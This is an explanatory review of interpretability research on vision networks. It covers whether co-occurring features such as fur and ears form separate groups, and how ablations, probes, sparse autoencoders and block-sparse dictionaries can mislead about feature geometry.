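Removing a group of neurons can show whether a network depends on it. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects develop a separate system for each, without any built-in division. They also found varying degrees of separation for other visual categories.

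Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, returned to the face and object network, a VGG-16 trained on 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. They defined the face neurons as the 20 percent of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most impaired face recognition, and chose the object neurons in the same way.

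| Task | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy without the task's own neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 92.5% | 30.5% |
| Objects | 52.3% | 21.2% |

Miao and Dobs then kept the face neurons switched off and retrained the network on both tasks. Its accuracy recovered fully, even when they kept the object neurons switched off too. The original groups were important to that trained network, but the tasks didn't require those neurons. Miao and Dobs did not establish whether other neurons became specialised or whether the work spread more widely.

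This network's two tasks are also very different, which is an obvious reason for it to divide. Identifying a person requires telling apart very similar faces, while the object task covers hundreds of different kinds of thing. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, recognises animals and buildings as part of a single task.

### Removing neurons that prefer faces or scenes

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) looked for groups in a network trained without labels. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, while keeping the output numbers as independent of one another as possible.

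To find the groups, the researchers showed the network separate sets of images of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, as well as scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other sets. In the convolutional layers, they counted each filter at each position as a separate unit. In one late layer, 35.7 percent of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6 percent in an untrained network.

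Prince and colleagues then trained a final layer to assign the 1,000 ImageNet labels. They set one group of units at a time to zero and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring labels.

| Units removed | Classes with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Dog breeds, and objects often shown with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
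| Body-selective | Animals and clothing |
| Scene-selective | Places and large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, and objects such as padlocks, wallets and book jackets |

When Prince and colleagues removed the face units, accuracy on the ten most affected classes fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. They chose the ten classes using half of the test photographs and measured the losses on the other half, so the result doesn't depend on picking classes that did badly by chance. Removing equal numbers of random units did not concentrate the losses in particular classes like this.

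These groups split up the animal bundle. Dog breeds depend most on units that also respond to faces, while other animals share a group with clothing. The scene units may include buildings in what they cover, but they also cover other places and large objects. The experiment also couldn't have identified an animal group as such, because none of the image sets was for animals.

The groups' names can also mislead. A group is named for the test images that activated it most, but the network may mainly use it for something else. When the word units were removed, for example, insects were among the classes that lost the most accuracy, even though they have no words on them. Prince and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet contains few words.

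The more strongly a class activated a group of neurons, the more accuracy the network tended to lose on that class when the group was removed. The correlation averaged −0.57, so activation accounts for about a third of the variation in losses. In a separate test, removing the face units from the first five layers greatly weakened the sixth layer's response to faces, which suggests that groups in earlier layers feed those in later ones.

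### Do separate losses mean separate groups?

Removing the face units harms some classes and removing the scene units harms others, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. This pattern may not prove that the units form two separate groups. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cautions that such experiments can be misleading about what a group does, in both brains and artificial networks.

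For example, suppose five neurons contribute to the scores for dog and house as follows.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to dog | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to house | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Removing neurons 1 and 2 takes away 70 percent of the dog score and 10 percent of the house score. Removing neurons 4 and 5 does the reverse. These losses suggest two groups, but the contributions change gradually from one neuron to the next, and neuron 3 contributes equally to both classes.

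The groups in the AlexNet experiment are separate partly by definition, since a unit had to prefer one set of images to every other set to be counted in a group. Prince and colleagues describe the groups as parts of a single code that the whole layer shares, not as independent modules, although recognising any one class depends on only some of the units.

A group for a category may form without training examples of that category. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes an AlexNet trained on 662,619 photographs chosen to exclude faces. The network still distinguished faces from other objects with 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.9 percent for a standard AlexNet. Features learned from other objects evidently carry over to faces, so a group's response to a bundle doesn't show that the group formed because the bundle's features appeared together in training.

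### Groups in the wiring

Each main layer of InceptionV1 has parallel branches that receive no input from one another until the layer combines their outputs. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes how neurons with similar functions gather in the same branch. According to Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features in one layer are in just one of its four branches. That would be practically impossible if training distributed features among the branches at random.

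Voss and colleagues suggest a positive feedback loop during training. For example, if the first filters in a branch happen to detect useful pieces of curves, later filters in that branch can easily combine them into curve detectors, which in turn favours learning more pieces of curves. Filter size could also play a part, because the curve features are in the branch with 5-by-5 filters, which cover a larger area than the 3-by-3 filters of another branch.

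Later layers offer some support for the role of filter size. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied five layers in the middle of the network, using dictionary entries instead of neurons. It found examples of specialisation in each layer, and similar features tended to be in branches with the same filter size across layers. The evidence is limited to selected examples, so it doesn't show how much of each branch is specialised.

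Curves appear on dogs' heads and on arches, so a group of curve features is useful for recognizing both animals and buildings. The branches are also part of the network's design, and training only determines which features each one contains.

In a network without branches, the weights themselves could reveal groups. One measure, the normalised cut, is low when connections are strong within two groups and weak between them:

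N = c/v_A + c/v_B

Here c is the total strength of the connections between groups A and B, and v_A is the total connection strength of the neurons in A, counting connections within A twice. Suppose fur and ear detectors each connect to a dog neuron with strength 0.9 and to a house neuron with strength 0.1, while window and door detectors do the reverse. For the animal and building groups, c is 0.4 and v is 4 for each group, so N is 0.2. If every connection had strength 0.5, N would be 1.

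A low value would still need to be compared with the value for the same weights in shuffled order, because a search for the best division will find some grouping even in random connections. A low value also would not show what the groups detect. A clear division into animals and buildings seems most likely in the last layers, since edge and curve detectors in the early layers can feed both dog and house detectors.

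## Can the tools that find features tell a bundle from a single feature?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can tell a bundle from a single feature only if the images let them separate its members. If fur and ears always appear together, a probe can't separate them, and a sparse autoencoder can do so only if their strengths vary. Both tools can also make features that a network stores at right angles appear to overlap. This affects most measurements of angles in real networks, because researchers usually get the feature directions from one of these tools.

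### Two probes, one direction

Suppose a layer stores fur along (1, 0) and ears along (0, 1), and every photograph in a collection shows both or neither. Photographs with both have activations of (1, 1), and the rest have (0, 0). The photographs labelled "fur" are exactly those labelled "ears", so a probe for fur and a probe for ears end up with the same weights, along (0.71, 0.71). The cosine similarity between the probes is 1, while that between the features' true directions is 0. The probes would still be identical if the strengths of the features varied, because the labels record only whether each feature is present.

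Photographs that show fur but no ears help a linear probe tell the two features apart. Their activations are (1, 0), so the probe can match both sets of labels exactly only with weights along (1, 0) for fur and (0, 1) for ears. Real activations contain noise, however, so a few such photographs may have little effect.

The result also depends on the type of probe. One type subtracts the average activation of images without the concept from the average of images with it. Another fits weights that predict the label. If fur and ears are equally common on-off features with correlation r, the first type gives (1, r) for fur and (r, 1) for ears, and the cosine between them is 2r/(1 + r²). The table compares the two types when the noise variance in each activation is a tenth of a feature's variance.

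| Correlation between fur and ears | Cosine from averages | Cosine from fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true cosine is 0 in every row. Fitted weights do better here, but in real data they can pick up noise and unrelated features.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) applied the method based on averages to two convolutional networks trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, which are labelled for 40 attributes. Attributes that often appear together, such as beards and moustaches, had similar directions, and attributes that rarely do, such as moustaches and makeup, had nearly opposite ones. Beards and neckties look nothing alike, but both are common in photographs of men, and their directions were also similar.

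Some of this overlap may be in the networks themselves, but the table shows that the method could produce it even if the networks had none. The overlap also affects tests of what a network uses. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives the example of a direction for "striped" that also encodes "red". A test that used this direction to measure how sensitive the network is to stripes would include the effect of redness.

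Erogullari and colleagues corrected their directions by adding a penalty for any departure from right angles. After 300 more rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular and separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. This is useful for editing images, since adding a necktie is less likely to also add a moustache. But the right angles come from the penalty, so they aren't evidence of how the networks store the concepts. If ears lay 60 degrees from fur, at (0.50, 0.87), a probe perpendicular to fur, along (0, 1), would still respond strongly to them.

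A safer remedy is to use data with counterexamples, in which one feature appears without the other. Erogullari and colleagues also used computer-generated birds, where 70 percent of the birds with a given beak had one particular tail and the other 30 percent had different tails. Ordinary photographs may lack such counterexamples, but small regions of a photograph can provide them. In the made-up dog photograph from earlier, 76 of the 80 patches with fur contain no ears. Using patches works best in early layers, because the activations for a patch in a later layer also depend on its surroundings.

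### When one dictionary entry is cheaper than two

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to confuse, but its training can favour merging. In a common version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations of the dictionary entries:

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here h is the list of activations, h′ is the reconstruction, zᵢ is the activation of entry i, and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Each entry has length 1.

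If fur and ears are both present at strength 1, two separate entries each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single entry along (0.71, 0.71) represents the same point with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the merged entry has the lower loss because its total activation is smaller. Merging also helps autoencoders that keep only the k highest scores, because it frees one of the k places.

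Merging adds more error when the strengths vary independently. If each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, merging adds an average of 1/12 to the squared error, as in the toy model, and reduces the penalty by an average of 0.29λ. Merging is then worthwhile only if λ is above about 0.28, and the true threshold is higher because this comparison leaves out how the penalty shrinks activations.

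A dictionary with spare entries can add a merged entry to the separate ones. If fur is present at 0.8 and ears at 0.3, the merged entry can supply 0.3 of each with an activation of 0.42, and the fur entry can supply the remaining 0.5. The activations then total 0.92, compared with 1.1 for the separate entries alone, and the reconstruction is still perfect. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions an earlier account of the same problem, in which a dictionary has an entry for "red triangle" as well as entries for "red" and "triangle".

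### Were the composed features wrong?

One of the two-dimensional toy models described earlier stored two pairs of features on separate axes. Every input contained one feature from each pair, as a picture might combine one of two colours with one of two shapes. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's two hidden activations. Most dictionary entries pointed diagonally between the axes, so they represented combinations such as "red triangle". Adding an extra penalty on similar entries did not fix this.

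Commenters questioned whether this was a failure. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane, and features along other axes could have produced the same points. In one version of the data, the two features in an input always had the same strength, so every point lay on a diagonal. One of the experimenters agreed that the intended features weren't the natural ones for that data.

When the strengths varied independently, the points filled a square. Entries along either the axes or the diagonals can rebuild every point in the square. The activations add up to an average of 1 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the penalty slightly favours the diagonals.

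A diagonal dictionary needs two entries to rebuild an input with only one feature. By the same calculation, the axes incur a lower penalty once about 22 percent of inputs contain a single feature. In the experiment, though, autoencoders still didn't reliably find the original features when 75 percent of inputs contained only one. The penalty can't explain that result, and one commenter suspected that training had got stuck before reaching the best solution.

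### Absorption

A sparse autoencoder can also go wrong when only one feature depends on the other. Suppose ears never appear without fur, but fur often appears without ears. The ear entry can then take over the fur direction and represent "fur plus ears", while the fur entry becomes inactive whenever ears are present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this effect in *A is for Absorption* and called it feature absorption.

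Absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect and reduces the penalty. If δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, the average sum of the two activations is

P(fur and ears) × (2 − δ) + P(fur alone)

If fur appears in 25 percent of images and ears in 5 percent, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when the absorbing entry can be longer than the others. If every entry has length 1, the sum falls to 0.27, which is still an improvement.

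Chanin and Wilken-Smith's team tested this using four features at right angles to each other and an autoencoder with four dictionary entries. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could appear only with another, it absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one but still recovered the other two features, which were independent.

Absorption can occur even if the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When the specific feature appeared with the general one 95 percent of the time, the general feature's entry activated at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the general feature was alone. Absorption was also partial when the strength of the general feature varied.

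The evidence from real networks in "A Is for Absorption" comes from language models. In one, a dictionary entry that seemed to represent words starting with S was inactive on "short", because an entry for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. The paper reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

If the same thing happened in an image classifier, the fur entry would be inactive on every photograph with visible ears. Anyone who counted which entries were active together would conclude that fur and ears never occur together, even though ears appear only with fur.

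### Hedging

Absorption requires enough entries for both features. When there are too few, an entry for one feature can include part of another, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. This happens because reconstructing two features imperfectly can produce less error than reconstructing one perfectly.

Suppose a dictionary has an entry for fur but none for ears, and 20 percent of the images with fur also show ears. If the entry represents only fur, the missing ears add an average squared error of 0.20 across the images with fur. Adding 0.2 times the ear direction to the fur entry reduces this error to 0.16. The entry then points slightly towards ears, although most images with fur don't show any.

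In a toy model with the same 20 percent figure and ears that never appeared alone, the ear component of the single entry was about a quarter of its fur component. When the features were negatively correlated, the entry had a negative component instead. When they were positively correlated but could each appear alone, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging. A dictionary with an entry for each feature also prevented it and recovered both directions. These results are encouraging for loose bundles, although the correlation in this test was weak.

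The table shows how these problems would affect fur and ears stored at right angles.

| Outcome | Fur entry | Ear entry | Cosine between entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Merged | (0.71, 0.71) | None | None |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Hedged | (0.97, 0.24) | None | None |

Hedging is hard to measure in a real network because the true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues instead added 64 entries to existing dictionaries, continued training, and checked whether the old entries changed along the directions of the new ones. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 entries on two language models. They found hedging in every dictionary, and it was much more severe in the smaller ones.

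Since larger dictionaries reduce hedging but increase absorption, changing the size alone won't remove both. The Matryoshka autoencoder, in which progressively larger parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations on their own, reduces absorption. But its smallest parts are in effect small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging.

### Do dictionary entries match labelled concepts in images?

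Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the dictionaries of vision models against human labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, another large vision model, using dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. The labels covered 312 bird attributes, such as throat colour, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

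For each label, they looked for the single dictionary entry whose activity best matched it, and then for a group of up to three entries that matched it together, counting the label as present if any entry in the group was active. Groups consistently did better than single entries, as expected if dictionaries split concepts across entries. The CLIP dictionaries still scored well below probes trained on the same outputs, so much of the labelled information was available to a probe but not isolated in a few entries.

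An entry can still match a label because of co-occurrence. It could match "umbrella", for example, by responding to wet streets. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images meant to differ in one respect. The generator changed one attribute in the 2,933 bird pairs and removed one kind of object in the 2,534 scene pairs. If an entry represents umbrellas, removing the umbrella should switch it off even though the street is still wet.

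For one kind of autoencoder on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries mostly matched the labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. For the scenes, matches to the labels improved up to about 512 to 1,024 entries and then levelled off. In dictionaries larger than that, responses to the edits worsened for three of the four kinds of autoencoder. A larger dictionary has more entries that happen to correlate with a label, which could explain why the two tests give different results. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

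These pairs separate features that usually occur together, but they are hard to make. Human reviewers rejected 36 percent of the scene pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They reviewed every scene pair kept in the collection, but not every bird pair, and a blind recheck suggested that about a tenth of the unreviewed bird pairs were faulty.

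The evaluation also casts doubt on some easier measures. An image-similarity score like the one Qin and colleagues used for Sparse CLIP barely differed between trained and untrained autoencoders.

### Using position to separate features

Position can help separate features that appear in the same photograph. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. They found that an ordinary autoencoder had an entry for a park bench that was also active on the surrounding grass. They therefore grouped the patches of each image into regions, based on how close the patches were and whether the model's attention linked them, and added two penalties to training. One discourages an entry from being active in several regions, and the other encourages the patches in a region to share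 a small set of entries.

In one layer, the average overlap between an entry's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Part of this gain is expected, because Liao and colleagues used the same method to make the regions for training and scoring.

This method groups patches, whereas a block-sparse dictionary groups its entries. The first penalty could help separate a bench from grass, or a dog's head from its tail. The second penalty could make it harder to separate features within one region, such as the ears and fur on a dog's head, because it favors describing the whole region with fewer entries.

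## Are co-occurring features stored at right angles, side by side or merged?

Studies of trained vision networks have not settled whether co-occurring features are stored at right angles, side by side or merged. In DINOv2, features that are active together are only slightly more likely to point in similar directions, which is compatible with all three arrangements. Researchers have also found groups of related directions in vision networks, but most of the groups they describe represent variations on one property, such as the orientation of a curve, rather than sets of parts such as fur, ears and eyes.

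### What would count against the toy models?

The toy models stored bundled features at right angles when they had enough dimensions, and side by side or merged when they had fewer. An angle of 90, 60 or 0 degrees between the features for fur and ears would therefore fit one toy model or another.

In every arrangement, two features from the same bundle have a higher cosine similarity, on average, than two features from different bundles. The last column of the table gives the correlation, across all pairs of features, between cosine similarity and whether the pair shares a bundle (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't).

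| Arrangement | Average cosine within a bundle | Average cosine between bundles | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs in two dimensions | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three pairs as a hexagon | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.58 |
| Three merged pairs, 120 degrees apart | 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two sets of three as an octahedron | 0 | −0.33 | 0.41 |
| Two sets of ten in ten dimensions, in opposite pairs | 0 | −0.10 | 0.22 |

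The last row is an idealised version of the experiment with two sets of ten features. Its arrangement is perfectly orderly, but sharing a bundle accounts for only 5 percent of the variation in the cosines, because each feature points opposite to one other feature and is at right angles to the remaining 18. In a layer with room for every feature to have its own axis, all the cosines would be zero and there would be no correlation.

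A weak positive correlation is therefore little evidence against the toy models. A negative correlation would be much stronger evidence, because it would mean that features cancel each other out in images that contain both. A correlation of zero would count against the toy models only if the layer had too few dimensions to store all its features at right angles and the researchers had found the true feature directions.

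### Dogs, muzzles and bedrooms in AlexNet

Fong and Vedaldi compared the directions of their probes in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Each probe is a list of 256 weights, one per filter, and most concepts have one probe for outlining the concept and another for recognizing it. The table lists the five concepts nearest to each of four examples, with their cosines. For comparison, two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero.

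| Concept | Nearest when outlining | Nearest when recognising |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | Muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| House | Building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56, bandstand 0.54, watchtower 0.52 | Path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54, chimney 0.53, earth 0.52 |
| Wheel | Bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54, wheelchair 0.53, water wheel 0.48 | Headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52, road 0.51, license plate 0.49 |
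| Bedroom | No outlines for scenes | Headboard 0.90, bed 0.85, pillow 0.84, footboard 0.82, shade 0.74 |

Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the outlining probes group similar kinds of objects, while the recognition probes group wholes with their parts. This is only a tendency, since the outlining list for dogs also contains three parts.

How they trained the probes could explain much of the difference. For recognition, they averaged each filter's activation over the whole photograph and used labels that record only whether the concept is present. Bedrooms and headboards tend to appear in the same photographs, so their probes learn from similar labels. For outlining, they trained each probe only on photographs that contain its concept. The dog probe had to separate dogs from sofas and grass but rarely from cats, so little in its training made its weights differ from the cat probe's.

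The cosine of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that AlexNet stores bedrooms and headboards in nearly the same direction. In the earlier example of noisy activations, probes fitted to features with a correlation of 0.9 had a cosine of 0.57, even though the features were at right angles.

The outlining probes are a stricter test for parts, because a probe that marks the whole dog as an ear gets most of the dog's pixels wrong. Dog and ear still have a cosine of 0.72. But ears are hard to detect in this kind of network, so the ear probe may partly be detecting animals.

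There is a more basic problem. The toy models make predictions about pairs of parts, whereas this table compares each part with the whole. If two parts have cosines a and b with the whole, the cosine between the parts can be anywhere from

ab − √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)  to  ab + √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)

The recognition probes for muzzle and paw have cosines of 0.73 and 0.65 with the dog probe, so the cosine between them could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.99. They could be at right angles, with the dog probe close to their sum, or they could be almost identical. The dog figures therefore fit all three arrangements. The bedroom figures are more informative, because the headboard and bed probes must have a cosine of more than 0.5. Those two probes can't be at right angles, although the features themselves still could be.

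Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted probes. If the probe for a whole were the sum of the probes for its parts, subtracting one part should leave the others. When they subtracted torso from person, the nearest concepts were foot (cosine 0.12) and hand (0.10). Both are parts of a person, as expected, but the cosines are small, and grass was almost as close (0.09).

The building bundle does worse than the animal bundle here. Windows and doors are in neither list for house, so their cosines with house can't be above 0.52. Path and earth, which are not parts of a house, are in the recognition list, so they are at least as close to house there as windows and doors are.

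### Do features in DINOv2 form groups that are active together?

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger set of features in DINOv2, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries. DINOv2 represents each image patch as 768 numbers, which the autoencoder rebuilds from about eight active entries. DINOv2 learns from unlabeled photographs, so it isn't a classifier, but a single layer trained on its activations can assign labels.

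To look for groups, they built a co-activation matrix. Each cell is the product of two entries' activations, summed over all patches. Distinct groups would show up in the matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose two bundles of three entries are each active on a tenth of the patches, always with an activation of 1, and the two bundles are never active together. Dividing the sums by the number of patches gives eigenvalues of 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the drop after the second shows that there are two groups.

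The eigenvalues for DINOv2 declined smoothly, without a gap. Their curve lay between the curves for random activations with the same sparsity and for a shuffled version of the matrix. Fel and colleagues conclude that the entries are active together in patterns that differ from chance but don't form clear clusters.

This is evidence against a few large, separate blocks, such as one for animals and one for buildings, but weaker evidence against bundles in general. Thousands of small bundles with different sizes and frequencies would produce thousands of different eigenvalues, which could also decline smoothly. Bundles that share members, as bundles of animal or building parts often do, would further blur any gaps between the eigenvalues.

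Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar matrix to compare real photographs with generated images. They took 10,000 captioned photographs from the web, had four image generators make new images from the captions, and measured which DINOv2 entries were active together in each set. For the real photographs, the eigenvalues had a heavy tail, meaning that they declined gradually over a wide range. The generated images had a similar curve and a similar number of co-active pairs, but many of the pairs were different. They report no bundles of parts, so their matrix doesn't identify the groups that the DINOv2 study failed to find.

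### Do co-active features point in similar directions?

Fel and colleagues then compared the co-activation of each pair of features with the similarity of their directions. The correlation was 0.28, so co-activation accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in similarity. They conclude that co-activation has some influence on the geometry but is not the main principle behind it.

A correlation of 0.28 is slightly higher than the 0.22 for the orderly arrangement of two sets of ten. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because real co-activation varies by degree and nobody knows the true bundles in DINOv2. But the orderly arrangement shows that a small correlation needn't mean co-occurrence has little effect on how features are arranged.

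The unit of counting matters more, because the matrix adds up activations patch by patch, along with five extra vectors that DINOv2 computes for each image. Ears and eyes in different patches can therefore count as never appearing together, as in the earlier dog photograph. With eight active entries, a patch adds to only 28 of the 512 million possible pairs. The result mainly concerns features that appear at the same spot, such as fur and the ear it covers. Testing the bundles in the original illustration would require combining each entry's activations over the whole photograph before comparing pairs.

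The matrix also doesn't correct for how common each entry is. Three entries are active throughout the dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the image. Entries this common have high co-activation with many others, whatever the others represent. Pointwise mutual information would remove much of this effect, because it compares how often two entries appear together with how often they would by chance.

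Fel and colleagues point out that the positive correlation may partly follow from the method. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation as h′ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of entry i and dᵢ is its direction. Adding up the squared length of h′ over all patches gives

Σ ‖h′‖² = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where Cᵢⱼ is the co-activation of entries i and j. The left side can't be negative, so co-active entries can't mostly point in opposite directions. In practical terms, two opposite entries that are active on the same patch cancel out and waste two of its eight or so places. However, the sum includes each entry paired with itself, and a correlation also subtracts the averages, so the equation doesn't guarantee a positive correlation between different entries.

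To make their dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which could also raise the correlation. Suppose DINOv2 stored fur along (1, 0) and ears along (0, 1), and ears always appeared on patches with equally strong fur. The real activations would then lie along (1, 0) or (1, 1), and no average of them could point along (0, 1). The closest possible entry for ears would be 45 degrees from fur, with a cosine of 0.71, even though the network stored the two at right angles.

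The limit on active entries could have the opposite effect by keeping similar entries from being active together. Two entries that point in almost the same direction duplicate each other, so using both on one patch wastes one of the limited places. The relationship between co-occurrence and geometry in DINOv2 itself could therefore be weaker or stronger than 0.28.

### Opposites, borders and mixtures

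The directions in the DINOv2 dictionary are far from random. Most pairs have little similarity, but some directions form tight clusters, and a few pairs are nearly opposite, such as those for left and right, white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines.

The opposite pairs resemble the anticorrelated features in the toy models, since a patch on the left of an image can't also be on the right. But they are opposite values of one property, not features from different bundles. An animal part and a building part may be just as unlikely to share a patch, but most such pairs can't point in opposite directions, because each direction has only one opposite.

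The clusters seem to depend more on what features are used for than on which other features they appear with. Fel and colleagues picked the 100 most important entries for each of three tasks: classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. Each task's entries were more similar to one another than randomly chosen entries were, and they lay mostly within a few dimensions. The 50 most important entries for outlining all responded to borders, including the edges of animal ears and towers.

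This is nearly the opposite of the animal and building picture. Ears and towers belong to different bundles, but their border entries are in the same cluster. However, the similarity scores for these entries ignore the sign of the cosine, so some pairs within a task may point in opposite directions.

These patterns led Fel and colleagues to propose that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few reference points. The activation for a patch of a brown rabbit might be the sum of a point near "rabbit" among the animals, one near "brown" among the colours and one near "fluffy" among the textures.

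In this account, the members of a group are alternatives. Moving towards "rabbit" means moving away from other animals. Fur and ears could belong to different groups and still appear together in every photograph of a rabbit, so one bundle could contain features from different groups.

The design of the network gives some reason to expect this. A vision transformer mixes information between patches using attention heads. Each head outputs a weighted average, and the layer adds these outputs. In one test, Fel and colleagues rebuilt the patches of a single image from weighted averages of only ten reference points, about as accurately as with the sparse autoencoder. They describe their results as compatible with the account but not proof of it, because other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

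### Blocks of directions

If features come in groups, a dictionary could represent each group as a unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained dictionaries that do this, which they call block-sparse featurizers. An ordinary dictionary entry has one direction and one activation. A block has several directions, and when it is active it can use any combination of them:

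contribution of a block = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_b d_b

Two of the dictionary's three versions keep the k blocks with the largest contributions and set the others to zero. The third shrinks all the blocks and removes the smallest.

The first test of the method used artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The best-matching block for a shape recovered on average between 93 and 97 percent of that shape's variance, compared with about 53 percent for a single entry of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which divides each shape among several entries.

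Blocks also gave a shorter description of activations in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. Part of the saving comes from having fewer active entries to list. Identifying which 8 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 64 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 24 directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 198 bits. But each block requires recording more numbers, and the shortest descriptions used blocks with two to four directions. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three.

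If the features for fur, ears and eyes were always active on the same patches, putting them in one block would also shorten the description. A block could therefore contain either a bundle of parts or one property that varies.

The shape of the points within a block could help to tell separate features from a single varying property. If fur and ears had independent strengths, the points for patches containing both would fill an area, whereas a single varying property, such as orientation, would trace a curve.

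Curves are the clearest example. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for curves with different orientations, and an ordinary dictionary also divides the orientations among many entries, but a single block covered the full circle of orientations. As Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve, the block's contribution followed a closed loop. They split this loop into simpler parts that repeat once, twice and three times per rotation. These parts accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the loop's variance, respectively.

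Those figures give a rough idea of the angles. If each part is a circle and the remaining 11 percent is ignored, the cosine between two orientations that differ by an angle Δ, measured from the block's average, is

(0.59 cos Δ + 0.18 cos 2Δ + 0.12 cos 3Δ) / 0.89

This gives 0.68 for curves 30 degrees apart and −0.60 for curves that face opposite ways. Similar orientations are side by side and opposite orientations point roughly away from each other, much like the months in the text experiments. But these orientations are all values of one property, so the block doesn't show how InceptionV1 arranges the different parts of an object.

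Most of the other examples are also single properties or kinds of object.

| Block | Network | What varies within it |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | InceptionV1 | Orientation |
| Lighting | DINOv3 | Amount of light on a surface |
| Cabbage and cauliflower | DINOv3 | Leaves at one end, florets at the other |
| Pretzels | SDXL, an image generator | Appearance of the pretzel |

Fel and colleagues tested the lighting block on 12 computer-generated objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot. As they moved an artificial sun around each object, the block's strength followed the true brightness. The block was active for all 12 objects, so it represents something they share, not a bundle of parts that belongs to one of them.

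The example closest to a bundle comes from a picture of a rabbit. One block covers the face, with the nose and eyes in different regions of the block, and a separate block covers the ears. The nose and eyes are mostly on different patches, so the face block may represent a single property, position on the face, which takes one value per patch, rather than separate nose and eye features that are active together.

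Blocks were also better than single entries at detecting ImageNet classes. When Fel and colleagues chose the best single detector for each class, blocks with more directions generally did better. This could be because a block combines several parts of an animal, or because it captures more variations of one part. The score doesn't show which explanation is right. The published blocks also don't show how common bundles of parts are, because they are selected examples.

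### Would another network use the same arrangement?

Even a clear arrangement in one network might not appear in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that two networks can represent exactly the same features and still look very different, because they overlap the features differently.

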